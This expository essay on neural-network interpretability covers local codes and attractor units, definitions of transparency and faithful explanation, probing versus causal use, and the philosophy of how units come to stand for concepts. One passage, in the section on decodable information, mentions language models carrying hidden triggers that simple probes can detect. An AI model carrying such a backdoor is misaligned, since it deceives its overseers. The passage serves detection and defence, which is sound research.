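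Indirect effects also make the network harder to inspect. In the network of 1,000 units, "dog" could influence "bark" directly or through any of the other 998 units, and a negative indirect effect could cancel a positive direct one.

Marcus also distinguishes the correlations that deep networks learn from quantified statements, such as "all men are mortal", and from generalizations that allow exceptions, such as "dogs have four legs". A positive weight from "dog" to "four legs" is compatible with either kind of statement, so to find out whether the network treats three-legged dogs as possible, we have to see what happens when other inputs oppose that link.

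Many statements also involve roles, which raise the same problem as the red apple and the green pear. If the units for "dog", "cat" and "chase" are all active, we can't tell which animal is chasing the other. Shastri (2000), who was sympathetic to local codes, criticized Page's model for not addressing events, situations, actions and plans, and thought that representing them would lead to a more sophisticated localist approach. The commentary *Localist network modelling in psychology* (2000) describes a likely drawback: local networks represent information very simply, but modelling complex behaviour with them ultimately requires intricate structures designed by hand.

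*Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices* (Page, 2017) presents a face-recognition network whose units are easy to name but whose weights are hard to interpret. It has 110 units, one for each of 110 photographs, which show about 16 people with seven expressions. An observer could label a unit "the third man, smiling", for example. The network has 5,500 weights, 50 for each unit, which connect the unit to 50 inputs. Each input measures how strongly a certain pattern of light and dark is present across the whole face. A statistical procedure chose these patterns because they capture most of the variation among the photographs, and most such patterns have no everyday name. An observer can therefore tell which photograph the network has recognized without being able to read from the weights what makes it recognizable.

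The network also has no unit for a person or for smiling. Page describes how a similar network could learn a "happy" unit by pooling many examples and giving more weight to the inputs that indicate happiness. This would add a useful named unit, but the network's knowledge of happiness would again be a list of weights on unnamed patterns.

### The capacity objection

The oldest objection to local codes is that they need too many units, since n local units can represent only n things, while n on-off units in a distributed code can form up to 2<sup>n</sup> patterns. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao made the same objection about faces in a 2017 interview, saying that a person could possibly recognize any of six billion people, but the brain doesn't have six billion cells specialized for faces.

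Bowers answers that no one ever proposed a cell for every possible face. His theory needs far fewer cells because it assigns them only to familiar categories. Their number grows with what a person has learned to identify, not with everything the person might see. An unfamiliar face therefore has no unit of its own, and Bowers accepts that other codes must represent it. The lack of named units for unfamiliar things is a drawback for someone inspecting an AI system, because new situations are often the ones where we most want to know what the network is doing.

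Roy's looser definition allows a different answer. The reading model has 26 letter units for each of four positions, 104 in total, and together they can represent 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 strings. Each letter unit is local in Roy's sense, so local units can have exponential capacity if they stand for parts. The strings have no units of their own, and we read each one by combining the names of its letters. This works well for spelling because the parts are few, named and in a fixed order, but less well for faces because nobody has a comparable set of named parts for them.

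Page disputed one piece of evidence for the objection. In 1996 Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed recordings from 14 face-selective neurons in monkeys. The number of faces they could tell apart from the recordings grew exponentially with the number of neurons they used. They concluded that the code must be distributed, since with a local code the number of faces should grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. Page ran the same analysis on his network of 110 units. Each unit stood for one picture, and its input was larger the closer the current picture was to that one, with some random noise added. The units then competed, and the first to reach an activity of 1 gave the network's answer, which was correct every time.

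Page found the same exponential growth when he measured small groups of these units, leaving out the unit for the picture being shown. Each extra unit added 0.23 to 0.4 bits of information about the picture, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits for each monkey neuron. By the reasoning of the 1996 study, 100 of Page's units could represent at least 150 million faces, although he had built the whole network to recognize 110.

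The simulation shows that exponential growth isn't a sign of a distributed code. A local code still has room for no more than n things, because a new photograph would need a new unit. The growth occurs because units that lose the competition still carry information about which picture is present. This creates a difficulty for the transparency argument, because a later layer connected to all 110 units could use that information, while an observer who noted only the winner's name would miss it.

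For attractor networks, the capacity objection is weaker than the comparison between n and 2<sup>n</sup> suggests, because 2<sup>n</sup> is only an upper limit and these networks may fall far below it. With Hopfield's original rule, 1,000 units can store about 138 random patterns, fewer than the 1,000 things a local code could represent. Modern Hopfield networks can store exponentially many patterns, but their update calculates a separate share for every stored pattern, so in effect each pattern has its own attractor unit.

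### What a designer can guarantee

A designer can give a layer a finite set of states by using on-off units or by replacing its activity with the nearest entry in a fixed list. If training is supposed to produce the discreteness instead, researchers have to measure how discrete the layer became. The attractor layers that Lamb and colleagues trained, for example, became only somewhat more discrete.

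Whether each state matches one concept depends on how the weights are set. Page set the weights of his face network directly, so each unit matched its photograph. Training doesn't guarantee such a match, and Page notes that backpropagation, the standard method of error correction, typically doesn't produce a hidden unit for each word. Bowers's review *Grandmother cells and localist representations* (2017) reports that artificial networks often learn highly selective units. These findings are compatible because a network may have some highly selective units without having one for every concept, so testing is needed to find out which concepts have one.

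In *Stipulating versus discovering representations*, a commentary on Page's 2000 article, Plaut and McClelland objected to building in a match between units and concepts. They argued that stipulating meaningful units gives a theorist too much freedom, and that we learn more about why minds and brains are organized as they are by letting a network develop its own representations. That is a good reason for a psychologist to avoid hand-labelled units, but an engineer who wants a readable network may be glad to stipulate them, provided that the network still performs well.

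A designer can attach any name to a unit, but the name doesn't make the unit stand for the concept. Even when a unit matches its name well, the network may not use it. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, imagine a machine that measures a customer's health and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. An extra output lights a lamp whose colour shows which food is coming. The lamp is perfectly selective and easy to read, but removing it wouldn't change the meals.

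Thomas and French describe three ways a selective cell could be connected. It could be a dead end like the lamp, a bottleneck through which nearly all the relevant signals pass, or one contributor among many, whose loss would hardly matter. They think the third is most likely in the brain. Their main evidence comes from recordings of 219 neurons in monkeys that were sorting pictures into trees and non-trees. A computer program used the recordings to classify which kind of picture a monkey had seen, with 83% accuracy. Its accuracy did not change significantly when the 57 neurons that responded to only one category were left out, but fell substantially without 49 broadly tuned neurons, which responded to both categories but more strongly to one.

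The researchers left neurons out of the analysis but did not disable them in the monkeys, so the result shows that the selective neurons carried little information that the others lacked, but not which neurons the monkeys relied on. Each selective neuron also responded to only some of the pictures in its preferred category, so none represented a whole category such as "tree" by itself. In an artificial network, we can test more directly whether the network relies on a unit by switching that unit off. A designer can make sure that named units feed into the rest of the network by routing every signal through them, but we still have to check that later units respond to them as their names suggest.

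The designer has similar control over the links. Limiting each unit to a few incoming links leaves less to read, and using named inputs avoids the problem with Page's faces. We can test whether the statements we read from the links are true of the network. If the links into "bird" seem to mean "at least two of feathers, beak and wings", we can switch on "beak" and "wings", leave "feathers" off, and see whether "bird" becomes active.

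## What counts as transparency?

We can check one statement about a network, such as the rule for "bird", by switching a few units on and off. To call the whole network transparent, we first have to decide what the word means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and separated three senses of transparency:

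- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's numbers and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: we understand the learning procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a single solution.

### Lipton's senses applied to attractor units

Suppose a network like Zemel and Mozer's has 1,000 attractor units and 100 state units, all correctly named. It is decomposable, because each centre is a list of values for 100 nameable features and each strength is the probability of one concept. But nobody could step through it by hand in a reasonable time. A single update requires 100,000 squared differences to find the distances to the centres and 100,000 multiplications to blend the centres. At ten seconds per operation, one update would take a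 person nearly 70 eight-hour days, and the network needs several updates to settle.

Lipton points out that a large model can still be quick to use. A balanced decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, needs only about 20 questions to reach one of a million endpoints. An attractor network has no such shortcut, because each unit's share depends on the distances to all the other centres.

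By contrast, the eight-unit Hopfield network with three stored patterns is simulatable but not decomposable. A patient person could work through its 28 connections with pencil and paper, but its first unit is 1 in all three patterns and has no meaning of its own. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, and Lipton argues that a very large linear model or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

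We can misread the parts of a model even when each one has an explanation. Lipton's example is a linear model that predicts flu risk. The weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated. A link from "vaccinated" to "flu" could therefore mislead anyone who didn't know which other units feed into "flu", even if the link itself was easy to read.

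Whether an attractor network is algorithmically transparent depends on how its attractors were created. Hopfield's storage rule is a single formula, and Zemel and Mozer can place attractors directly from a list. We understand much less when training has to find attractors in a hidden layer. Noelle and Cottrell's first hidden-layer networks often failed to form attractors even for the patterns in their training set.

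A system can also have readable labels even if nobody understands its mechanism. Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, call a system interpretable if a user can study how it maps inputs to outputs mathematically, and comprehensible if it produces symbols, such as words, that help a user relate the input to the output. A system can be comprehensible but opaque, like a doctor who tells a patient which signs in the tests led to a diagnosis without explaining how the tests work. A network with a well-labelled attractor unit is also comprehensible but opaque if the weights behind that unit are unexplained.

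### Five conditions for a faithful explanation

Decomposability requires an explanation for each part, but Lipton gives no test of whether the explanation is correct. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from the company Guide Labs, propose conditions that we can test. They define a concept as a pair: something the model computes with, such as a unit, and a description of it for people. An explanation then divides the score of an output y among the concepts:

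ℓ<sub>y</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> φ<sub>c</sub>(y) + ρ(y)

Here ℓ<sub>y</sub> is the output score, φ<sub>c</sub>(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual, the part of the score that the explanation doesn't assign to any concept. A model is inherently interpretable, in their sense, if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the units in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
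2. Agreement: the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone changes a unit.
3. Validity: such changes put the network in states that its training covered.
4. Interpretation: the description of each unit is accurate.
5. Coverage: the named units account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the residual.

The agreement condition is an inequality:

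|Δℓ<sub>y</sub> − Δ̂ℓ<sub>y</sub>| ≤ ξ

Δℓ<sub>y</sub> is the change in the output score when we change the unit and run the network again. Δ̂ℓ<sub>y</sub> is the change we calculate from the explanation alone, before the rerun, and ξ is the tolerance.

Suppose a network labels a picture "dog", and an explanation attributes 2.0 of the score to the unit "fur". Switching off "fur" should then lower the score by 2.0, but when we try it, the score falls by only 0.4. The error is |−0.4 − (−2.0)| = 1.6, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the explanation fails. The unit does affect the output, but only a fifth as much as the explanation claimed. If the network converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, and "dog" started at 50%, its probability falls to 40% rather than the expected 12%.

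This could happen if "fur" had been inhibiting a unit for "paws", which became active once "fur" was off and added 1.6 to the score. It could also happen in an attractor network, where removing one attractor can let the state settle into a neighbouring one that leads to the same answer. A layer whose contributions add up to the score avoids both problems. If "fur" has an activity of 0.8 and a weight of 2.5, removing it lowers the score by exactly 2.0, so the tolerance can be zero.

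A correlation between predicted and actual effects wouldn't reveal this kind of error. If an explanation predicts falls of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for three pictures, and the actual falls are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is five times too large. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, therefore lists the average size of the error, which is 0.93 in this example, as a separate measure.

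The validity condition matters because a network can behave strangely in a state it has never been in. In Zemel and Mozer's network, the attractor units' shares always add up to 1. If we set the winner's share to zero and leave the others unchanged, we create a state that never occurs in normal use, and we may learn little about the winner's usual role. Madsen and colleagues accept two kinds of change: hiding part of the input, if the network was trained on inputs with hidden parts, and changing a concept's activity within its observed range.

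None of the five conditions requires discrete states, so a unit with smoothly varying activity can meet them all. Discreteness does make validity easier to achieve. An on-off unit has only one other state to switch to, and if it was sometimes on and sometimes off in training, neither state is new to the network. But switching it can still produce a new combination of states, because twenty on-off units have more than a million joint states, many of which may never have occurred in training.

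### Causal and semantic faithfulness

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation correctly describes what the unit does. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, which means that the description correctly states what the unit stands for and that the named units explain enough of the output to be worth reading.

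An explanation can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful. For example, a unit called "sports" may also carry information about gender, a fault known as leakage. The explanation may predict exactly what happens when we switch the unit off, but someone who relied on the name would not suspect that gender had affected the output.

Semantic faithfulness also fails when coverage is low. If the output score is 10 and the named units contribute 3, the arithmetic may be exact and every name correct, but most of the score is unexplained. In Page's face-recognition network, an explanation that mentioned only the winning unit would have low coverage if a later layer also used the losing units.

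### Information that a network carries but doesn't use

Researchers often study a layer with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the layer's activity. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from that layer, but the network may not use it, just as Thomas and French's food machine can choose a meal without its coloured lamp.

Trained networks also carry information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For one type of network, a probe could still identify the tense of new sentences with about 83% accuracy, practically the same as after training on mixed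 tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the word embeddings the networks started with. When networks trained on the full data started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%.

To find out whether a network uses information about a property, we have to change or remove that information and see whether the network's output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.

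| Property | Probe's accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

The two properties were almost equally easy to decode, but only the part of speech mattered for predicting words at that point in the network. The random control shows that part of the harm to word prediction came just from removing 585 directions. Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance across the six properties they tested.

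This method can also mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy of it. If two units both carry "red" and either is enough for the output, the output changes only when both are switched off. The network may also have already used the information in an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain the result for phrases.

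In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open, so the researchers knew what the network had to keep track of. They could decode both the number of open brackets and the distance between related brackets, but removing the directions for these properties had almost no effect on accuracy. When they instead blocked the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link. Further tests showed that the directions do help the network work out where to attend, so they are better described as "not necessary" than "not used". These transformers had only two layers, and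 Sharma and colleagues caution that tasks that combine several properties could show a smaller gap.

There is similar evidence from much larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that uses the activity of Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, to detect whether statements are true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Only 12 of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists reversed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe reversed about 6%, and removing the same number of random features reversed 1%.

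A model can even give a wrong answer while representing the right one internally. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly. In those cases, someone relying on the probe alone would have expected the model to answer correctly.

Decodable information is still useful when the aim is only to detect something. Barez and colleagues describe models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input. Simple probes separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, which is enough to raise an alarm even if nobody knows how the trigger works. Lizée's detector neurons, which fire when a register holds a particular pattern, are much like probes built into the network. A detector's firing can identify the current symbol, but the detector meets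 the nativeness condition only if its firing contributes to the output.

### What the five conditions leave out

The conditions cover only what happens after a concept unit becomes active. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable, and in their own model, Steerling, an ordinary transformer computes the concept activities. If the unit "tumour" is wrongly active in a medical network, a good explanation can show that it changed the diagnosis, but not why it became active for this patient. The attractor unit for BEG has the same limitation, since its name doesn't explain why DEG led to that unit.

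The equation also omits links between concepts. It has a term for the contribution of "dog" to the output and another for "animal", but none for the effect of "dog" on "animal". A network could therefore meet all five conditions without containing "dogs are animals" in any readable form. We could test such knowledge, as well as individual outputs, by extending the agreement condition to links. We would predict how much the activity of "animal" will rise when we switch on "dog", then rerun the network with "dog" on and compare the result with the prediction.

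An explanation can also be correct but useless. Barez and colleagues propose measuring usefulness directly by asking two groups of people to predict what the model will do on new inputs, one with the explanation and one without it. If the first group is right 75% of the time and the second 60%, the explanation improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. They suggest a similar comparison for how often people fix the model's errors. Such studies are expensive, and the results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that helps a specialist in neural networks may be useless to a doctor.

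### Other definitions of built-in interpretability

The least demanding recent definition requires little more than nativeness. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. The "fur" unit passes this test even though its explanation was wrong by a factor of five. Gao and colleagues also include designs in which some information bypasses the named concepts, though they regard this as a compromise.

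Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from the user instead. They require that a user can predict the model's outputs, that the model discards irrelevant information, that its concepts mean what they mean to people, and that it has a form the user can reason about. They consider the first requirement essential but not sufficient, because a person might predict every output without understanding how the model works inside.

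Checking every prediction would also be impossible for most models. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible versions. If the output depends only on ten on-off concept units, there are 1,024 cases, and a person could check them all in under three hours at ten seconds each. This is an advantage of discrete units, since graded activity has no finite list of cases. The advantage disappears quickly as the layer grows, because 30 on-off units have more than a billion combinations.

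In a later version of this theory, *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) require the concepts to determine the output completely, whereas Madsen and colleagues' Guide Labs conditions allow a residual as long as the explanation reports it. Barbiero and colleagues also limit explanations to combinations a person can follow, which excludes a rule with a thousand parts even if every part has a clear name. By that standard, correct names aren't enough for a large model. They found that Steerling's predictions depend on about 500 concepts, too many for a person to inspect easily.

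*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that definitions built around human concepts can lead researchers to look only for what is easy to find. They would then miss structure that affects a model's behaviour but matches no human concept. The coverage condition helps somewhat, because a large residual is a sign that something is missing. But it can't identify what is missing, or detect a second meaning in a unit that already has a name.

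Anyone who claims that a network of attractor units is transparent should therefore be able to answer these questions:

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Who needs to understand the network, and for what purpose? | State the user and the task before testing |
| Does the unit help produce the output? | Change the unit and run the network again |
| Does the explanation predict the size of the effect? | Compare the predicted and actual changes, with a tolerance set in advance |
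| Is the test state one the network is used to? | Compare it with the states that occurred in training |
| Does the name describe everything the unit carries? | Look for other information in the unit and test whether it affects the output |
| How much of the output do the named units explain? | Report the residual |
| Why did the unit become active? | Trace its activity back to the input |
| What do the links between units encode? | Switch on one concept and predict the change in another |
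| Can the intended user do anything with the explanation? | Compare people's predictions or repairs with and without it |

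## What makes a unit stand for a concept, apart from its label?

An explanation can predict every output correctly and still mislead us if its units have the wrong names. To check a name, we need to know what makes a unit stand for a concept, such as dogs, before anyone labels it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that people overlook this problem when a model comes with readable labels.

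### Removing the labels

Wentworth's example is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler can each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. If each of the five variables has two possible values, the model needs only 11 probabilities: one for the season, two each for rain and the sprinkler, four for the wet pavement and two for slipperiness. A program can then calculate other probabilities, such as the probability that it rained if the pavement is slippery.

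None of these calculations depends on the variables' names, so the program would give the same answers if we replaced "season", "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings. The same code could also describe someone's sleep, where the season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect sleep quality, and sleep quality affects the next day's productivity.

Wentworth concludes that we have to check whether a node marked "tree" really tracks trees, just as we would with an unlabelled neuron. With an unlabelled network, we are at least not tempted to think we already know. The argument applies to attractor units too. If we rename Zemel and Mozer's unit for BEG "X17", the network settles exactly as before, and its discrete states don't help us recover the name.

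Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his advice that researchers who call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see if they can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Three pages of McDermott's paper concern the misuse of "is a", a common name for links between concepts, according to a summary with the same title as the paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009). So we have to check the names of links as well as units, because the name "is a" doesn't make a link from "dog" to "animal" encode the fact that dogs are animals.

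Mitchell finds the same fault in the names of tests. A program can do well on a "reading comprehension" benchmark by exploiting statistical shortcuts, without having the general ability the name suggests. Similarly, a "dog detection" test with no wolves or foxes could make a unit look more specific to dogs than it is.

Statisticians have had a similar argument about factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations among many measurements. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name a factor and then treat it as something real beyond the data. "Verbal ability", for example, is only shorthand for the correlations among certain tests. But Everitt also thought such a variable could be extremely helpful to a scientist with a theory about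 what it stands for. The name is then a hypothesis that results from a new verbal test could contradict.

### How much do size and design help?

A commenter on Wentworth's post accepted its main point but called the title too strong. The commenter argued that a model with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000 to solve the same problem, though neither is interpretable in practice if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. This is a good point about simulatability, since a person can work through 11 probabilities by hand. But that person would learn only that one node is usually on when another is, not that the first node stands for rain.

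Another commenter, who works on probabilistic programming, argued that a learned model can keep its meaning if people design the set of models that the learner chooses from. One example was a system that describes a series of measurements over time by combining standard components, such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. A component that repeats every 12 months is periodic whatever we call it, so the label "periodic" passes Wentworth's test. This argument works for mathematical properties, which we can identify from the calculation, but not for "rain", because the calculation doesn't show what the numbers measure.

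A designer can also connect a node to the world. The program could look up the season in a calendar and get the state of the sprinkler from a sensor on its valve. This gives us a good reason to trust the labels, but the connection can fail. If the pipe has burst, the valve may be open while the sprinkler is dry. Wentworth pointed out in the discussion that variables in ordinary programs do stop matching what they supposedly represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind.

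It is also unclear how far design can go. The commenter who compared parameter counts expected a model of the whole world to need millions of parts or more, most of them learned from data, and expected that nobody would know how to name them all. According to *Insofar as you’ve missed reality’s ontology*, a light push towards sparsity leaves a deep network almost as messy as before, while useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less compute-efficient.

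### Dogs, and foxes at dusk

Suppose a unit becomes active for 100 pictures, of which 90 show dogs and ten show foxes at dusk. Ten of these activations are errors if the unit stands for "dog", but none are if it stands for "dog or fox at dusk". The same pictures activate the unit in both cases, so we can't tell from a list of them which description is correct.

Many philosophers think that nothing can represent the world unless it can also misrepresent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. This is a mistake only if their mental state means "cat" and not "cat or crumpled paper". We can always avoid attributing an error by adding an "or" to the meaning, so the philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984.

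Causal accounts hold that a state is about the things that cause it in the right way. Both dogs and foxes seen at dusk activate our unit, so these accounts need a rule for which causes count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several such rules.

Under one rule, a unit stands for whatever activates it in normal conditions. Suppose only dogs activate a unit in good light, but foxes also activate it at dusk. If good light is the normal condition, the unit means "dog". But it could equally mean "dog in good light", or mean "dog" by day and "dog or fox" at dusk. For an artificial network, we also have to decide which conditions are normal, and dusk would be among them for a wildlife camera that runs mostly at night.

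Functional accounts explain what a state represents by what the state is for. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, so functions allow for mistakes. Functions are usually explained by natural selection. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the neurons on, so detecting dogs seems to be the neurons' function. But neurons for detecting anything that looks like a dog would have saved the same rabbits, and so might neurons for detecting a certain kind of predator.

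In an artificial network, training takes the place of selection. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state can also acquire its function through learning. If a state has learned to detect dogs, a fox that activates it after training produces an error. Fodor objected that the same fox would have activated the state if it had appeared just before training ended, so we could say that the learner had acquired "dog or fox" instead. Appealing to the teacher's intention would explain the state's meaning in terms of what the teacher meant.

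The way an artificial network was trained provides a partial answer to Fodor. If the training set contains pictures of foxes at dusk labeled "not a dog", a network that calls them dogs has a higher error, and training changes its weights to reduce that error. The response is therefore a mistake by the standard used in training. But if none of 10,000 training pictures shows a fox at dusk, a perfect detector of dogs has exactly the same error as a perfect detector of things that are either foxes at dusk or dogs. The training labels also set a standard only for the network's output, not for its hidden units.

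Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, compares what would happen if dogs or foxes stopped activating the unit. Foxes activate it only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped activating it, foxes would stop too. If foxes stopped, dogs would still activate it. We could try something like this with an artificial network by retraining two copies, one to stop responding to dogs and the other to stop responding to foxes at dusk.

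Two objections to Fodor's solution are especially relevant to artificial networks. First, a researcher can switch a unit on directly, just as a microelectrode can make a neuron fire, and this doesn't depend on how the unit responds to dogs. Second, the network receives only pixels. If dogs activated the unit only through a single pattern of pixels, a unit that stopped responding to the pattern would also stop responding to dogs. But if dogs came to look different, the unit would stop responding to them and still respond to the pattern. By Fodor's test, the unit would then stand for the pattern rather than for dogs. In practice many patterns can activate the unit, so there is no single link on which all the others depend.

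According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no generally accepted way to separate the causes that fix a meaning from those that don't. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts can't solve this kind of indeterminacy and proposes a new functional account based on explanation. Someone who needs to debug a network has to work without agreement among philosophers, but may not need a single answer.

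### Meaning from use

Use-based accounts look at what a state leads to, such as later inferences in the system. Suppose our unit activates another unit called "has an owner". A fox at dusk then activates both units, and the network wrongly classifies the fox as having an owner. The description "dog" explains this mistake better than "dog or fox at dusk", but the longer description better predicts when the unit will activate. Reporting that the unit responds to dogs and to foxes at dusk, and that later units process all of them as dogs, tells someone inspecting the network more than either name alone.

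This description still relies on the name "has an owner", which needs the same check. If we keep explaining each unit by its links to other units, we never reach anything outside the network. Structure does narrow down what the units could stand for. If we knew that the five nodes of the causal diagram stood for season, rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slipperiness, but not which was which, only two of the 120 possible assignments would fit the arrows, and those two differ only in which node is rain and which is the sprinkler. But without that list we couldn't rule out the sleep model, which fits the arrows equally well.

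Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols. A reader who already knows Chinese can interpret them, but the reader supplies that meaning. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have meaning within the system itself. The random symbols in Lizée's registers have the same problem.

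Harnad proposed to ground symbols in two kinds of representation that aren't symbols. An iconic representation preserves the shape of what the senses receive, such as the image a horse casts on the retina, and lets the system judge how similar two inputs are. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from the things a learner might confuse with them. "Horse" names the category these features pick out, and the system can define further symbols by description, such as "zebra" as a horse with stripes. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features.

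This would connect a unit to the world independently of our label, but the connection can be ambiguous. The features that distinguish a category depend on what else the learner has to tell it apart from. A network that was never trained to separate dogs from foxes may have a dog unit that relies on features both animals share.

Researchers disagree about whether the symbol grounding problem remains open. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) discusses Steels's claim to have solved it, but argues that the problem is badly posed because it rests on the mistaken view that thought is symbol manipulation. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) treats the problem as legitimate and concludes that none of the many proposed solutions really explains how a symbol can be about something.

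Large language models raise a similar question, because they learn mostly from text and represent words as vectors (lists of numbers). In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five senses of grounding and argue that the important one is reference, the connection between a representation and what it is about in the world. They think some language models have it, especially those further trained with human feedback, because their causal history connects them to the world in the right way. They also argue that learning from images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If they are right, something in a language model can refer to dogs, but we would still have to find out which units do so and whether those units also refer to foxes at dusk.

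### Would another learner have the same concepts?

So far we have assumed that the network has some concept close to one of ours. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is one reason to expect this. Under this hypothesis, many different minds in the same environment will come to use roughly the same abstractions, because some ways of summarizing that environment are useful to almost any learner.

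Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove theorems about when one learner's concepts can be translated into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Each explains the relationship between the parts with a latent, a hidden variable that they don't observe directly. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

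- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other, so P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from either part alone, so H(Λ | X<sub>1</sub>) and H(Λ | X<sub>2</sub>) are both at most ε. H is the uncertainty about Λ that remains, in bits, and ε is a small tolerance.

The temperature of a gas is an example. If two well-separated regions of a container are in equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature from either one. Once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed motion of the molecules in one region barely helps us predict the motion in the other.

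The main theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. This is because all the information the two parts share must pass through the mediating latent. If we can work out "dog" from either part, "dog" is shared information, so the mediating latent must contain it. So when Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use to explain the same two parts.

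Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Alice's latent mediates but isn't redundant, it isn't guaranteed to be a function of Bob's. Bob could use either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his latent, since each trivially accounts for the relationship between the two. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from X<sub>1</sub> alone and from X<sub>2</sub> alone.

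The theorems allow for approximation. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips came up heads, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, so the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are very close to fair.

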